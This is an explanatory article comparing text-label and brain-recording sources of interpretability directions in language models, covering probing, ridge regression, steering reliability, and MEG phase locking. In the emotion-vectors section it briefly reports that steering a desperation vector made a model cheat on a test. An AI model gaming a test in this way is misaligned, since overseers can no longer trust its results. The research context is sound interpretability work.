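# Brain recordings or text labels as the source of directions for explaining language models

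## What is a direction in a language model, and where can one come from?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the direction, a vector in the space of those numbers that is proposed as the model's representation of some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence or how common a word is. Researchers can use a direction to measure the property while the model runs, or to push the model's output towards more or less of it.

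Most directions are text-label directions, which researchers learn from text that somebody has labelled or sorted by the property of interest. In a few recent studies, mostly preprints, researchers have instead learned brain-derived directions by relating the model's internal numbers to recordings of human brain activity. Some researchers hope that a measurement from outside text makes a direction more trustworthy, and others doubt that it can.

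### Hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer rewrites every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, so the same word has a different hidden state at every layer. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) writes a hidden state as *x* with two indices, one for the token's position and one for the layer. Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence yields 280 hidden states, or about a million numbers.

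A hidden state of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where geometry works as it does on paper. A direction *v* is an arrow in this space, also written as a list of 3,584 numbers. If the arrow has length one, the dot product *v·h* (found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results) is how far the hidden state *h* lies along it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

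The idea that properties correspond to arrows is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed arrow led from male words to female ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the present name popular. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the hypothesis a compact form:

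*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

The hidden state is roughly a sum of vectors, one for each concept the model encodes at that point. If it were exactly such a sum, adding another concept's vector would insert that concept.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two arguments for the hypothesis that language models represent features as directions. Much of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, which handle directions with little distortion, and transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states, which preserves direction better than length. The paper also points to repeated successes with sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal. However, it calls the strong form of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer-based language models. That leaves the weak form, that some features are directions.

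The best-known exception is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found them arranged in calendar order around a circle in the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday". A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. Engels and colleagues also took the circle to represent time continuously, because phrases about the time of day moved a weekday towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this continuous reading in Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence against it. Clock times moved a weekday's hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the state along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. The weekdays behave more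 like seven separate points, so a point halfway between two hidden states need not represent anything halfway between their meanings.

Word order poses a different problem. Zhang and McCoy point out that adding the directions for "2", "1" and "7" gives the same sum in any order, yet even small networks can learn to reverse a sequence. They propose mathematically binding each item to its position before adding. This keeps the arithmetic linear, but a concept no longer has one fixed direction.

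How well a direction captures a property also depends on how the researcher defines that property. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear readouts could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but when Nanda and colleagues used "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a named model, layer, feature and set of texts. Word frequency seems suited to a single direction because it is one quantity that runs from rare to common without wrapping round, though one direction may still not be enough.

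### Reading and steering

To read a property from a hidden state, a researcher computes a score, *w·h + b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant. To steer, the researcher changes the hidden state itself while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength. For instance, *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) scales *v* to length one and adds it at a chosen layer, for every token of the prompt and the generated text, at strengths from −5 to 5, where negative values steer the model in the opposite direction.

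*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the best weights for reading a property can be almost at right angles to the arrow that adds it. For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and each unit of property A adds (0.1, 1) to it while each unit of property B adds (0, 1). The second number mixes A and B, so the only way to read A cleanly is to ignore that number and multiply the first by ten. The reading weights are therefore (10, 0), about 84 degrees from (0.1, 1), the arrow that adds A. Such cases require very long weight vectors or very long arrows. The paper also proves that the two must nearly coincide when both have lengths near one.

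A good reading also doesn't show that the model uses the property, since a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

### A frequency direction from labelled text

Word frequency is a convenient example because the labels need no human judgement. In *A synchronized multimodal neuroimaging dataset for studying brain language processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted how often Chinese words appear in a corpus from the Xinhua news agency and took the logarithm of each count. The logarithm keeps a few extremely common words from dominating the scale.

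The first method is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the property from hidden states. The researcher runs many sentences through the language model, saves the hidden state *h* of each word at one layer, and pairs it with the word's log frequency. A regression then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that bring *w·h + b* closest to the true log frequencies. The direction is *w*, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state.

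With thousands of weights to set, an ordinary regression easily fits accidents of the sample. Ridge regression guards against this by adding a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, to the prediction error that it minimises. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write out the effect along each principal direction of the data, the axes along which the hidden states vary without correlating with one another:

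weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples. Without the penalty, the divisor is close to zero for any axis along which the hidden states barely vary, so a tiny chance covariance there produces a very large weight. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above a minimum value.

The other recipe needs no regression. Take the most frequent words and the rarest, average the hidden states within each group, and subtract:

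*v* = mean(*h* of common words) − mean(*h* of rare words)

Andric built a difference-of-means direction from the 50 most and 50 least frequent words, at layer 11 of TinyLlama, a small open model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a variant that finds a direction for a single noun by subtracting the average hidden state over a whole list of nouns from that noun's hidden state.

With two groups of words, a heavily penalised ridge probe gives the same direction as a difference of means. Emneby and colleagues note that as the ridge penalty grows very large, the probe's weights come to point along the covariance between hidden states and target. When the target has only two values, common and rare, that covariance points exactly along the difference of means. Lighter penalties give a different direction. Both methods can also mix frequency with other properties of words. Common words tend to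 be short, and many of them are grammatical words such as "the" and "of", so a direction from rare to common may depend a good deal on length or grammar, which the label alone does not separate from frequency.

To test whether such a direction steers the model, Andric generated text from 50 prompts at different steering strengths and measured the average log frequency of the generated words. Results of this kind are reported with three statistics.

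- Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.
- A permutation test asks how often chance would do as well. The researcher shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the difference each time, and reports the share of shuffles that match or beat the real one. With 1,000 shuffles this share, the *p*-value, cannot fall below about 0.001.
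- Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives each successive token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, although dull repetition scores low too.

Andric's difference-of-means direction raised log frequency by a very large amount (*d* = 1.67, *p* = 0.001) and had no detectable effect on perplexity (*d* = −0.07, *p* = 0.24). A random direction of the same kind had no detectable effect on log frequency (*d* = −0.02, *p* = 0.88). This control is needed because almost any large change to a hidden state alters the output somehow.

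### Three ways of recording a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. It divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, with about 100,000 in a typical dataset (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Wang and colleagues recorded 12 volunteers listening to about six hours of Chinese stories, using voxels 2 millimetres across and taking an image every 0.71 seconds. The blood response peaks several seconds after the nerve activity and fades gradually. The stories ran at roughly two and a half words a second, so each image combines responses to a dozen or more words.

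Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the faint magnetic fields that large groups of nerve cells produce when they are active together. Wang and colleagues recorded the same 12 people with 306 sensors, a thousand times a second, which gives several hundred measurements per word. But the sensors sit outside the head and several of them pick up the same source, so researchers have to infer where in the brain a signal began.

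Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. It tracks brain activity as quickly as MEG and is cheaper and more portable, but the skull blurs the voltages, so EEG locates the activity even less precisely than MEG does. In the ZuCo recordings, 30 people read sentences while researchers tracked their eyes to match each stretch of EEG to the word being read. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish, 2026) used these data and averaged over all 105 electrodes, which removes the information about location.

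These figures come from particular studies, and other equipment and settings give different values. But fMRI generally shows more precisely where brain activity occurs, while MEG and EEG show more precisely when it occurs.

Researchers usually connect such recordings with a language model through an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the procedure for fMRI. People hear or watch something in the scanner, and the researcher describes the stimulus at each moment as a list of numbers. Because the blood response lags behind the stimulus, the researcher gives the regression several delayed copies of the list, for example at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The researcher then uses ridge regression to fit a separate set of weights for each voxel, and scores the predictions on recordings not used for fitting. Repeating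 a stimulus lets the researcher estimate how much of the signal is consistent across repetitions, which limits how well any encoding model could predict it.

An encoding model's features can be a language model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues used hidden states from layer 7 of BERT, an early Google language model, and predicted brain activity best in regions associated with language. A language model's brain alignment is how well an encoding model built on its hidden states predicts held-out brain activity.

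### A frequency direction from a recording

An encoding model of this sort already contains directions. It assigns each voxel or sensor a weight for every number in the hidden state, and that list of weights is a direction in hidden-state space. In fMRI, each voxel has one such list per delay. The arithmetic is the same as for a text probe, except that the target is the brain signal a word evoked instead of the word's log frequency.

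Subramanian and colleagues at Kubo Technologies did this with EEG. They saved Qwen's hidden state for each word and compressed its 3,584 numbers to 50, because each reader's recording covered only about 5,000 words. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict one person's EEG power in a given band of brain-rhythm frequencies. For one fast band at layer 24, predictions correlated with the actual signal at 0.183 on average. The correlation fell to 0.001 when the team scrambled which signal belonged to which word, so the link, though weak, is not an artefact of the fitting.

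To get a direction for word frequency this way, a researcher needs a brain signal that rises and falls with frequency. They could compare each voxel or sensor with the log frequency of the words heard, keep the signal that follows it best, and regress that signal on the hidden states. The resulting weights would be the brain-derived direction. The researcher would use frequency to choose and name the signal, but would fit the weights to the signal itself. Andric reached a frequency-linked direction less directly, through a table of predicted MEG patterns for words.

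The quality of the result depends on how much of the signal concerns word frequency. Subramanian and colleagues found that word frequency, word length, position in the sentence and predictability together explained, on average, less than 1 per cent of the variance in EEG power in every band. A direction fitted to such a signal may well reflect something real about reading, but it would be a mistake to call it a frequency direction. Text labels, by contrast, are exact for every word and contain only what the person who chose them put in.

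### What the dispute is about

Andric objects that directions learned from text can "lack external grounding". In the case of word frequency, for example, the language model learned from text, the label is a count of words in text, and the usual test of steering is another word count. An error or accident common to all three would go unnoticed. On this view, agreement with a recording of a person listening to a story would be a kind of evidence that more text cannot supply, because the recording comes from a different instrument and a different system.

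The opposing view starts from the model, because the model is what needs explaining. Emneby and colleagues do not discuss brain-derived directions, but they state the standard on which this view rests, which they call intervention faithfulness. It measures how closely the change in output after someone alters a direction matches the change expected if the model used that direction for the property. In one of their tests, they take the value along a direction for a person born in the 1980s, copy it into the hidden state for a person born in the 1920s, and check whether the birth decade that the model predicts moves to the 1980s. Researchers can run such tests on a model as often as they like, whereas in neuroimaging, as Emneby and colleagues note, the weights of a readout cannot be tested by intervention. On this view, if the question is what the model computes, tests on the model would be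 enough, and recordings of another system would be unnecessary.

The two positions differ on how to judge a direction that changes the model's output as predicted but matches nothing in the brain recordings. Such a direction meets the standard of intervention faithfulness. Someone who asks for external grounding would still want to know whether it controls the property its label names.

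## How far can directions learned from text labels be trusted?

A probe can read a property that the model never uses, because each layer of a transformer responds only to particular combinations of the numbers in a hidden state. Such a property often correlates with one the model does use. Suppose a model uses word frequency to choose its next word. Common words tend to be short, so a probe for word length would do fairly well on the same hidden states. A researcher looking only at the probe's accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model uses length.

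### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe may also succeed just by recognising words. "House" has the same log frequency wherever it appears, so a probe with thousands of weights can in effect memorise a list of words and their frequencies. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe on these labels. The second probe can only memorise, so its score shows how well a probe can do by memorising alone. Subtracting that score from the real probe's score gives what Hewitt and Liang called selectivity.

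High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed two small models through training and measured selectivity for twelve properties, including the log probability of single tokens, which is close to word frequency. It also measured how strongly the models' prediction error depended on the probes' directions, again compared with a control task. For several properties, selectivity rose and then levelled off, while the dependence peaked early in training and then fell.

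In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests more directly whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They used a probe to find the directions that predict the property, removed those directions from the hidden states, and measured how the model's performance changed. If performance stays the same, the model was probably not relying on those directions.

Removing a direction and pushing along it can give different results. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, for instance that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that follows from the premises at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but the models themselves answered correctly only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. Ding and Zhang then took pairs of commonsense questions with cause and effect swapped,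 and computed a direction from the differences between the hidden states for the two questions in each pair. Removing this direction from Qwen 2.5 7B eliminated 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while removing a random direction had no detectable effect. Yet pushing the hidden state along the same direction changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 per cent of the wrong answers.

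The direction therefore seems to contribute to the computation without controlling the answer by itself. The experiments were small (30 pairs for the removal, 42 questions for the replacement), and Ding and Zhang take the failed push as a sign that any effect was too small to detect, rather than as proof that there was none.

### Why ordinary regression picks the wrong axes

A simpler reason some probe directions fail is how regression sets the weights. The previous section quoted Emneby and colleagues' formula for a ridge probe's weight along each principal direction of the data. The formula takes a few lines to derive.

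Hidden states do not correlate across principal directions, so the regression splits into a separate small problem for each one. Along one of them, let *z*ⱼ be the position of example *j*, *f*ⱼ its value for the property (both with the average subtracted), and *w* the weight. Ridge regression picks the *w* that minimises

Σ(*w z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + *λw*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w*(Σ*z*ⱼ² + *λ*) = Σ*z*ⱼ*f*ⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples *n* turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

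*w* = covariance ÷ (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Even if an axis is unrelated to the property, its covariance with the property in any finite sample will differ slightly from zero, typically by about *σ*_z *σ*_f ÷ √*n*, where *σ*_z and *σ*_f are the standard deviations of the positions along the axis and of the property. Regression without a penalty divides this covariance by the variance *σ*_z², which gives the axis a weight of about *σ*_f ÷ (*σ*_z √*n*). This weight is larger when the hidden states vary less along the axis.

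With 8,000 examples and a property whose standard deviation is 1, an informative axis with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the property gets a weight of 0.3. An irrelevant axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, nearly four times as much. A ridge penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to both variances, which reduces the informative axis's weight to 0.13 and the irrelevant axis's weight to about 0.0001.

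The irrelevant axis has little effect on the probe's predictions, because its weight of 1.1 multiplies positions of around 0.01. The probe can therefore be accurate even though its weights, used as a direction, point mostly along an axis unrelated to the property. A real hidden state has many such axes. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with people's birth years within three standard errors of zero.

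### Regularisation tested by intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences on two models, comparing an unregularised probe, a ridge probe and a direction from distributed alignment search on each. Distributed alignment search starts from a random direction, copies the value along it from one input's hidden state into another's, and checks how close the output is to what it should be after this change. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to bring the output closer. Because it optimises intervention faithfulness directly, rather than prediction of the property, its result is a useful reference for directions fitted in other ways.

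The first model is a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers in each hidden state. Shai and colleagues had trained it on sequences from a random process that switches among three conditions and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best prediction of the next one depends on how probable each condition is, given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what the model should output after any change to the probabilities.

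The second is Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to predict the true birth years from the hidden state of the name's last token at layer 8. They then copied the value along each direction from one person to another, as described in the previous section. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the birth decade the model then predicts and that of the person the value came from.

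| Model | Direction | Prediction error of the probe | Intervention loss | Angle to distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
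| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the direction that predicts best is the worst at steering. In Llama, the unregularised direction had no effect, since its loss of 13.7 is the same as Emneby and colleagues got with no intervention. The ridge probe and distributed alignment search roughly halved the loss. Their directions are 26.3 degrees apart, which is close because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly 90 degrees apart. The match is particularly notable because the ridge probe was trained only to predict.

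The interventions still gave only partial control. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 3.7 decades with no intervention, 2.7 with the ridge direction and 2.5 with distributed alignment search.

The usual safeguard is to test a probe on new examples, and in Llama this would have revealed a problem with the unregularised probe. Its error rose from 0.05 on the examples used for fitting to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). In the small transformer, the same test would have missed the problem, because the unregularised probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet steering with it still had almost no effect.

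The main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance covariance from sampling cannot explain that result. Yet about 92 per cent of the probe's squared weight sat on one axis along which the hidden states hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues do not settle why that axis covaries slightly with the property.

The ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.83 and little overlap with the top principal direction, whose variance was 25,570. This suggests that ridge regression does not simply favour whatever varies most.

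The recommendation to regularise has caveats. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention loss mostly using the same data on which they reported results, although they had only about a dozen penalties to choose from. In Llama, penalties larger than the best one made the intervention worse again. The evidence covers only one large model and one numerical property, whereas most probes in practice classify texts. Interventions can also give misleading results if they push hidden states to values that never occur naturally, although copying a value from a real person reduces that risk.

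All three directions in Llama were learned from the same correct birth years, so one of them had no effect because of how it was fitted, not because of its labels.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings ran into this problem more than a decade ago. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal and heartbeat interference, and the second picks up only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second sensor detects the brain signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such an input a suppressor variable,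 a term from statistics.

The weights (1, −1) are a filter, which is the set of weights that best recovers the signal from the measurements. The pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes. Here it is (1, 0), because only the first sensor responds to the signal. The filter and the pattern differ whenever the noise is uneven or correlated across measurements.

In a language model the measurements are the numbers in the hidden state. Suppose each unit of a property adds 1 to the first number and 0.1 to the second, so the pattern is (1, 0.1). Suppose also that both numbers fluctuate independently for unrelated reasons, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. The second number moves less but is much quieter, and a good readout should rely on it. The best weights come from dividing each entry of the pattern by its noise variance:

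filter ∝ (1 ÷ 100, 0.1 ÷ 0.01) = (0.01, 10)

The dot product of the filter and the pattern is 1.01, and their lengths are about 10 and 1.005. The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees.

The filter is about ten times better than the pattern at reading out the property. One unit of the property shifts the filter's score by 1.01, against noise with a standard deviation of about 1. Using the pattern as weights gives the same shift, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 10.

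The filter may not work for steering, however. When the property naturally rises by ten units, the first number goes up by 10 and the second by 1. Pushing along the filter until the second number has risen by 1 moves the first by only 0.001, a combination that a change in the property would never produce. If the later layers use the first number to determine the property, the push will have almost no effect. The pattern is safer because it moves both numbers as they normally move together, but only an experiment can show which number the later layers use.

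Removal tests have the same problem. Projecting the filter direction out of these hidden states removes the second number but leaves the first, which still rises by 1 for every unit of the property. Projecting out the pattern direction leaves nothing that varies linearly with the property.

Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying the filter by the two noise variances gives (0.01 × 100, 10 × 0.01), or (1, 0.1), which is the pattern. The full covariance also includes variation caused by the property itself, but that variation lies along the pattern, so it does not change the direction.

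Real probes show gaps of this size. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and patterns of 150 classification probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern and the difference of means pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also varied more when the researchers refitted each probe on different subsets of the data.

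A difference of means therefore estimates the pattern. A two-group ridge probe becomes a difference of means as the penalty grows (see the previous section), so raising the penalty gradually moves the probe from filter to pattern. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how well the direction detected each property and how strongly it steered the model at 14 points along this path. They did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. Stronger steering changes more of the model's behavior overall, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

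Reading worked best with directions towards the filter end, where a random text with the property scored higher than a random text without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading in all six combinations of model and property, and in 59 of 60 cases in a wider test across layers. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means.

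The results for sentiment were less clear-cut. The best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly. Most of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that the pattern also worked better than the filter in image models. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background can mislead a classifier about the bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter to the pattern.

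### When steering fails or reverses

A direction computed as a difference of means can still steer a model badly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that its effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Tan and colleagues (2024) reported that steering often moves individual answers the opposite way from what was intended. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. So a vector that works well on average may not work on a particular prompt.

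The training text explains some of the unreliability of directions learned from text labels. Joschka Braun studied 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. One question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. To build a direction for impatience, the researcher runs the model on the question with B filled in as the answer, then with A, and subtracts the second run's hidden states from the first's. The difference reflects both the impatient choice and the change of letter. Varying which letter marks the impatient choice, equally across many questions, should cancel out the effect of the letter. But Tan and colleagues used balanced data and still traced part of the unreliability to the models' preference for particular answer tokens.

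Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model too. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the datasets or the behaviours, since the models had little else in common. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual training questions pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along their average difference. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If he is right, neither better labels nor a better way of fitting a single direction would be enough to make steering reliable in these cases.

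Braun also built directions for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The directions differed clearly but performed about equally well overall. So more than one direction can steer the same behaviour, and if two methods produce different directions for the same property, that doesn't mean one of them is wrong.

Azizi and colleagues trace reversals to a small part of the steering vector, made up of "sharp" directions. A tiny change to the vector along a sharp direction causes a large and erratic change in the model's next-token probabilities. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks, such as keeping a positive tone and disagreeing honestly with misconceptions, sharp directions typically made up 1 to 5 per cent of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector. Subtracting them improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. The labelled examples stayed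 the same, so the improvement came from how the vector was processed.

Azizi and colleagues also report that the uncorrected vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. Their measure may overstate the problem, because it counts an input as reversed whenever the unwanted token is more probable than the wanted one after steering. If the model strongly favoured the unwanted token before steering, the input would count as reversed even if steering had shifted the model slightly towards the wanted token. Braun's measure avoids this by comparing each steered answer with the unsteered one. A text probe in Andric's MEG study also steered the wrong way, so reversal is not confined to differences of means.

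In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker wanted a direction for questions to which a model does not know the answer. They had each model answer 4,000 factual questions six times, with "I don't know" allowed, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. But the models declined to answer most of the questions, and between 68 and 92 per cent of the "unknown" group were refusals. With these labels, the difference of means mainly separated questions the model declines from questions it gets right.

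Steering along this direction did make the models decline more often. The rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that a model had not given consistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it kept repeating. If the direction represented what the model doesn't know, steering should arguably have affected both kinds of error. It would not have to if the direction represented declining to answer, and no choice of penalty would turn one kind of direction into the other.

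### Emotion vectors

The most striking success for text-derived directions is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Without using brain recordings, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stories about situations, feelings and emotional behaviour, and extracted a pattern in the hidden states for the emotion in each story. According to *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, the researchers used these patterns both to read the model and to steer it.

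One of the reading tests varied the dose in a text about a person taking the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to unsafe levels, the hidden states moved further along the fear vector. A vector that only detected words like "afraid" should not respond to a larger dose. When a text contained several characters with different emotions, the model represented each character's emotion separately.

To test causation, the researchers strengthened or weakened the vectors while the model ran, and its output changed in keeping with the emotion. In one case, they strengthened the vector for desperation while the model was taking a test, and it began to cheat.

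This matters for Andric's complaint that text-derived directions are only ever checked against more text of the same kind. Cheating on a test has little in common with the content of a story about a desperate person, so a vector that captured only the vocabulary of desperation would be unlikely to cause it.

The result is hard to weigh against the failures above because Luo Lab reports the direction of the effects but not their size, and does not compare them with the effects of random vectors of equal strength. It is also less certain that the vector represents desperation than that it affects cheating. Stories about desperate people usually also involve urgency and the threat of failure, and either might lead a model to cheat. Separating these from desperation would require more stories, such as ones about people who are in a hurry but not desperate.

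### Which failures could brain data repair?

Replacing text labels with brain recordings changes only the regression's target. The unregularised probe for birth year would have been just as useless with any other target, because its weights came from dividing small covariances by tiny variances.

Brain data may make this worse. The chance part of each weight shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Labelled words are practically unlimited, but Subramanian and colleagues had only about 5,000 recorded words per reader. Their brain signal also correlated only weakly with the hidden states, so the genuine covariance was smaller relative to the covariance that arises by chance. Ridge penalties help here as they do with text. Compressing the hidden states beforehand also helps, if it drops the axes along which they vary little.

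The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to directions learned from brain recordings, although neuroimaging terminology can obscure it. Haufe and colleagues class encoding models as forward models, whose parameters are patterns, because they describe how brain measurements arise from something else. That is true for the brain, but for the language model the same weights are a filter, because they extract a brain signal from its hidden states. Anyone who wants to steer the model with these weights should first convert them into a pattern, as with a text probe. Recordings also would not help with a behaviour that no single direction can capture, or with a property that the model represents but does not use.

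The remaining problem is that labels can mix up two properties, such as answer letters with impatience, refusals with ignorance, or short words with common ones. A brain recording could help if part of the signal followed one property and ignored the other. But these faults are easier to fix in the text. Researchers can balance the letters, leave out the refusals, or compare common and rare words of equal length. The case for brain data would be strongest for a property that nobody can label cleanly but that produces a clear signal in a recording.

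## How were directions built from brain recordings and compared with text directions?

To compare the two sources, Andric steered TinyLlama with frequency directions derived from MEG brain recordings and from text, and measured how much each direction changed the words the model wrote.

Andric measured how closely the signals from different MEG sensors were synchronized, built a word atlas (a table that gives each word a pattern of brain activity), and reduced the atlas to 20 axes. A linear map from TinyLlama's hidden states to those axes then provided the directions for steering.

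### Phase locking

The recordings, by Wang and colleagues, are of 12 people listening to 60 Chinese stories. The stories contain 52,269 words, 9,153 of them distinct. The volunteers answered comprehension questions after every story, and each got at least 87 per cent right in the MEG sessions, so they were evidently paying attention.

Andric ignored the strength of the signal at each sensor and looked at timing instead. Filtering a sensor's signal to the theta band, 4 to 8 cycles per second, leaves a wave. The wave's phase is how far it has got through its current cycle, written as an angle. Two sensors are phase-locked if the difference between their phases stays constant, even if one always lags behind the other. The phase-locking value measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

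PLV = | (1/*T*) Σ exp(*i*(*φ*₁(*t*) − *φ*₂(*t*))) |

Here *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are the phases at the two sensors, and the sum runs over *T* moments. *Complex Pearson Correlation Coefficient for EEG Connectivity Analysis* explains the formula as an average of arrows. Each moment contributes an arrow of length one at the angle of the phase difference. If the difference is always 40 degrees, the arrows coincide and their average has length 1. If it is 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half, the average has length 0.71. Arrows spread evenly around the circle cancel out, so their average has length 0.

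*On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* warns that the term "phase-locking value" is used for two different measures. The original averages over many repetitions of an event, and the other averages over time within a single recording. Andric's measure is the second kind, since the story plays only once. Short windows can make this measure misleading. Two unrelated rhythms at 5.0 and 5.1 cycles per second drift apart by only 72 degrees in two seconds, which gives a high phase-locking value of 0.94.

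*Multi-Dimensional Dynamics of Human Electromagnetic Brain Activity* notes that the phase-locking value is also sensitive to field spread, because two sensors that pick up the same source look synchronised even though only one region is active.

Andric computed the values in two-second windows, starting a new window every half second. The calculation used only the gradiometers, sensors that measure how the magnetic field changes over a short distance. A scanner of this type has 204 of them, which makes 20,706 pairs. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variance, then reduced the values for each window to 128 numbers. The stories run at about two and a half words a second, so one window covers around five words and the design loses most of MEG's fine timing.

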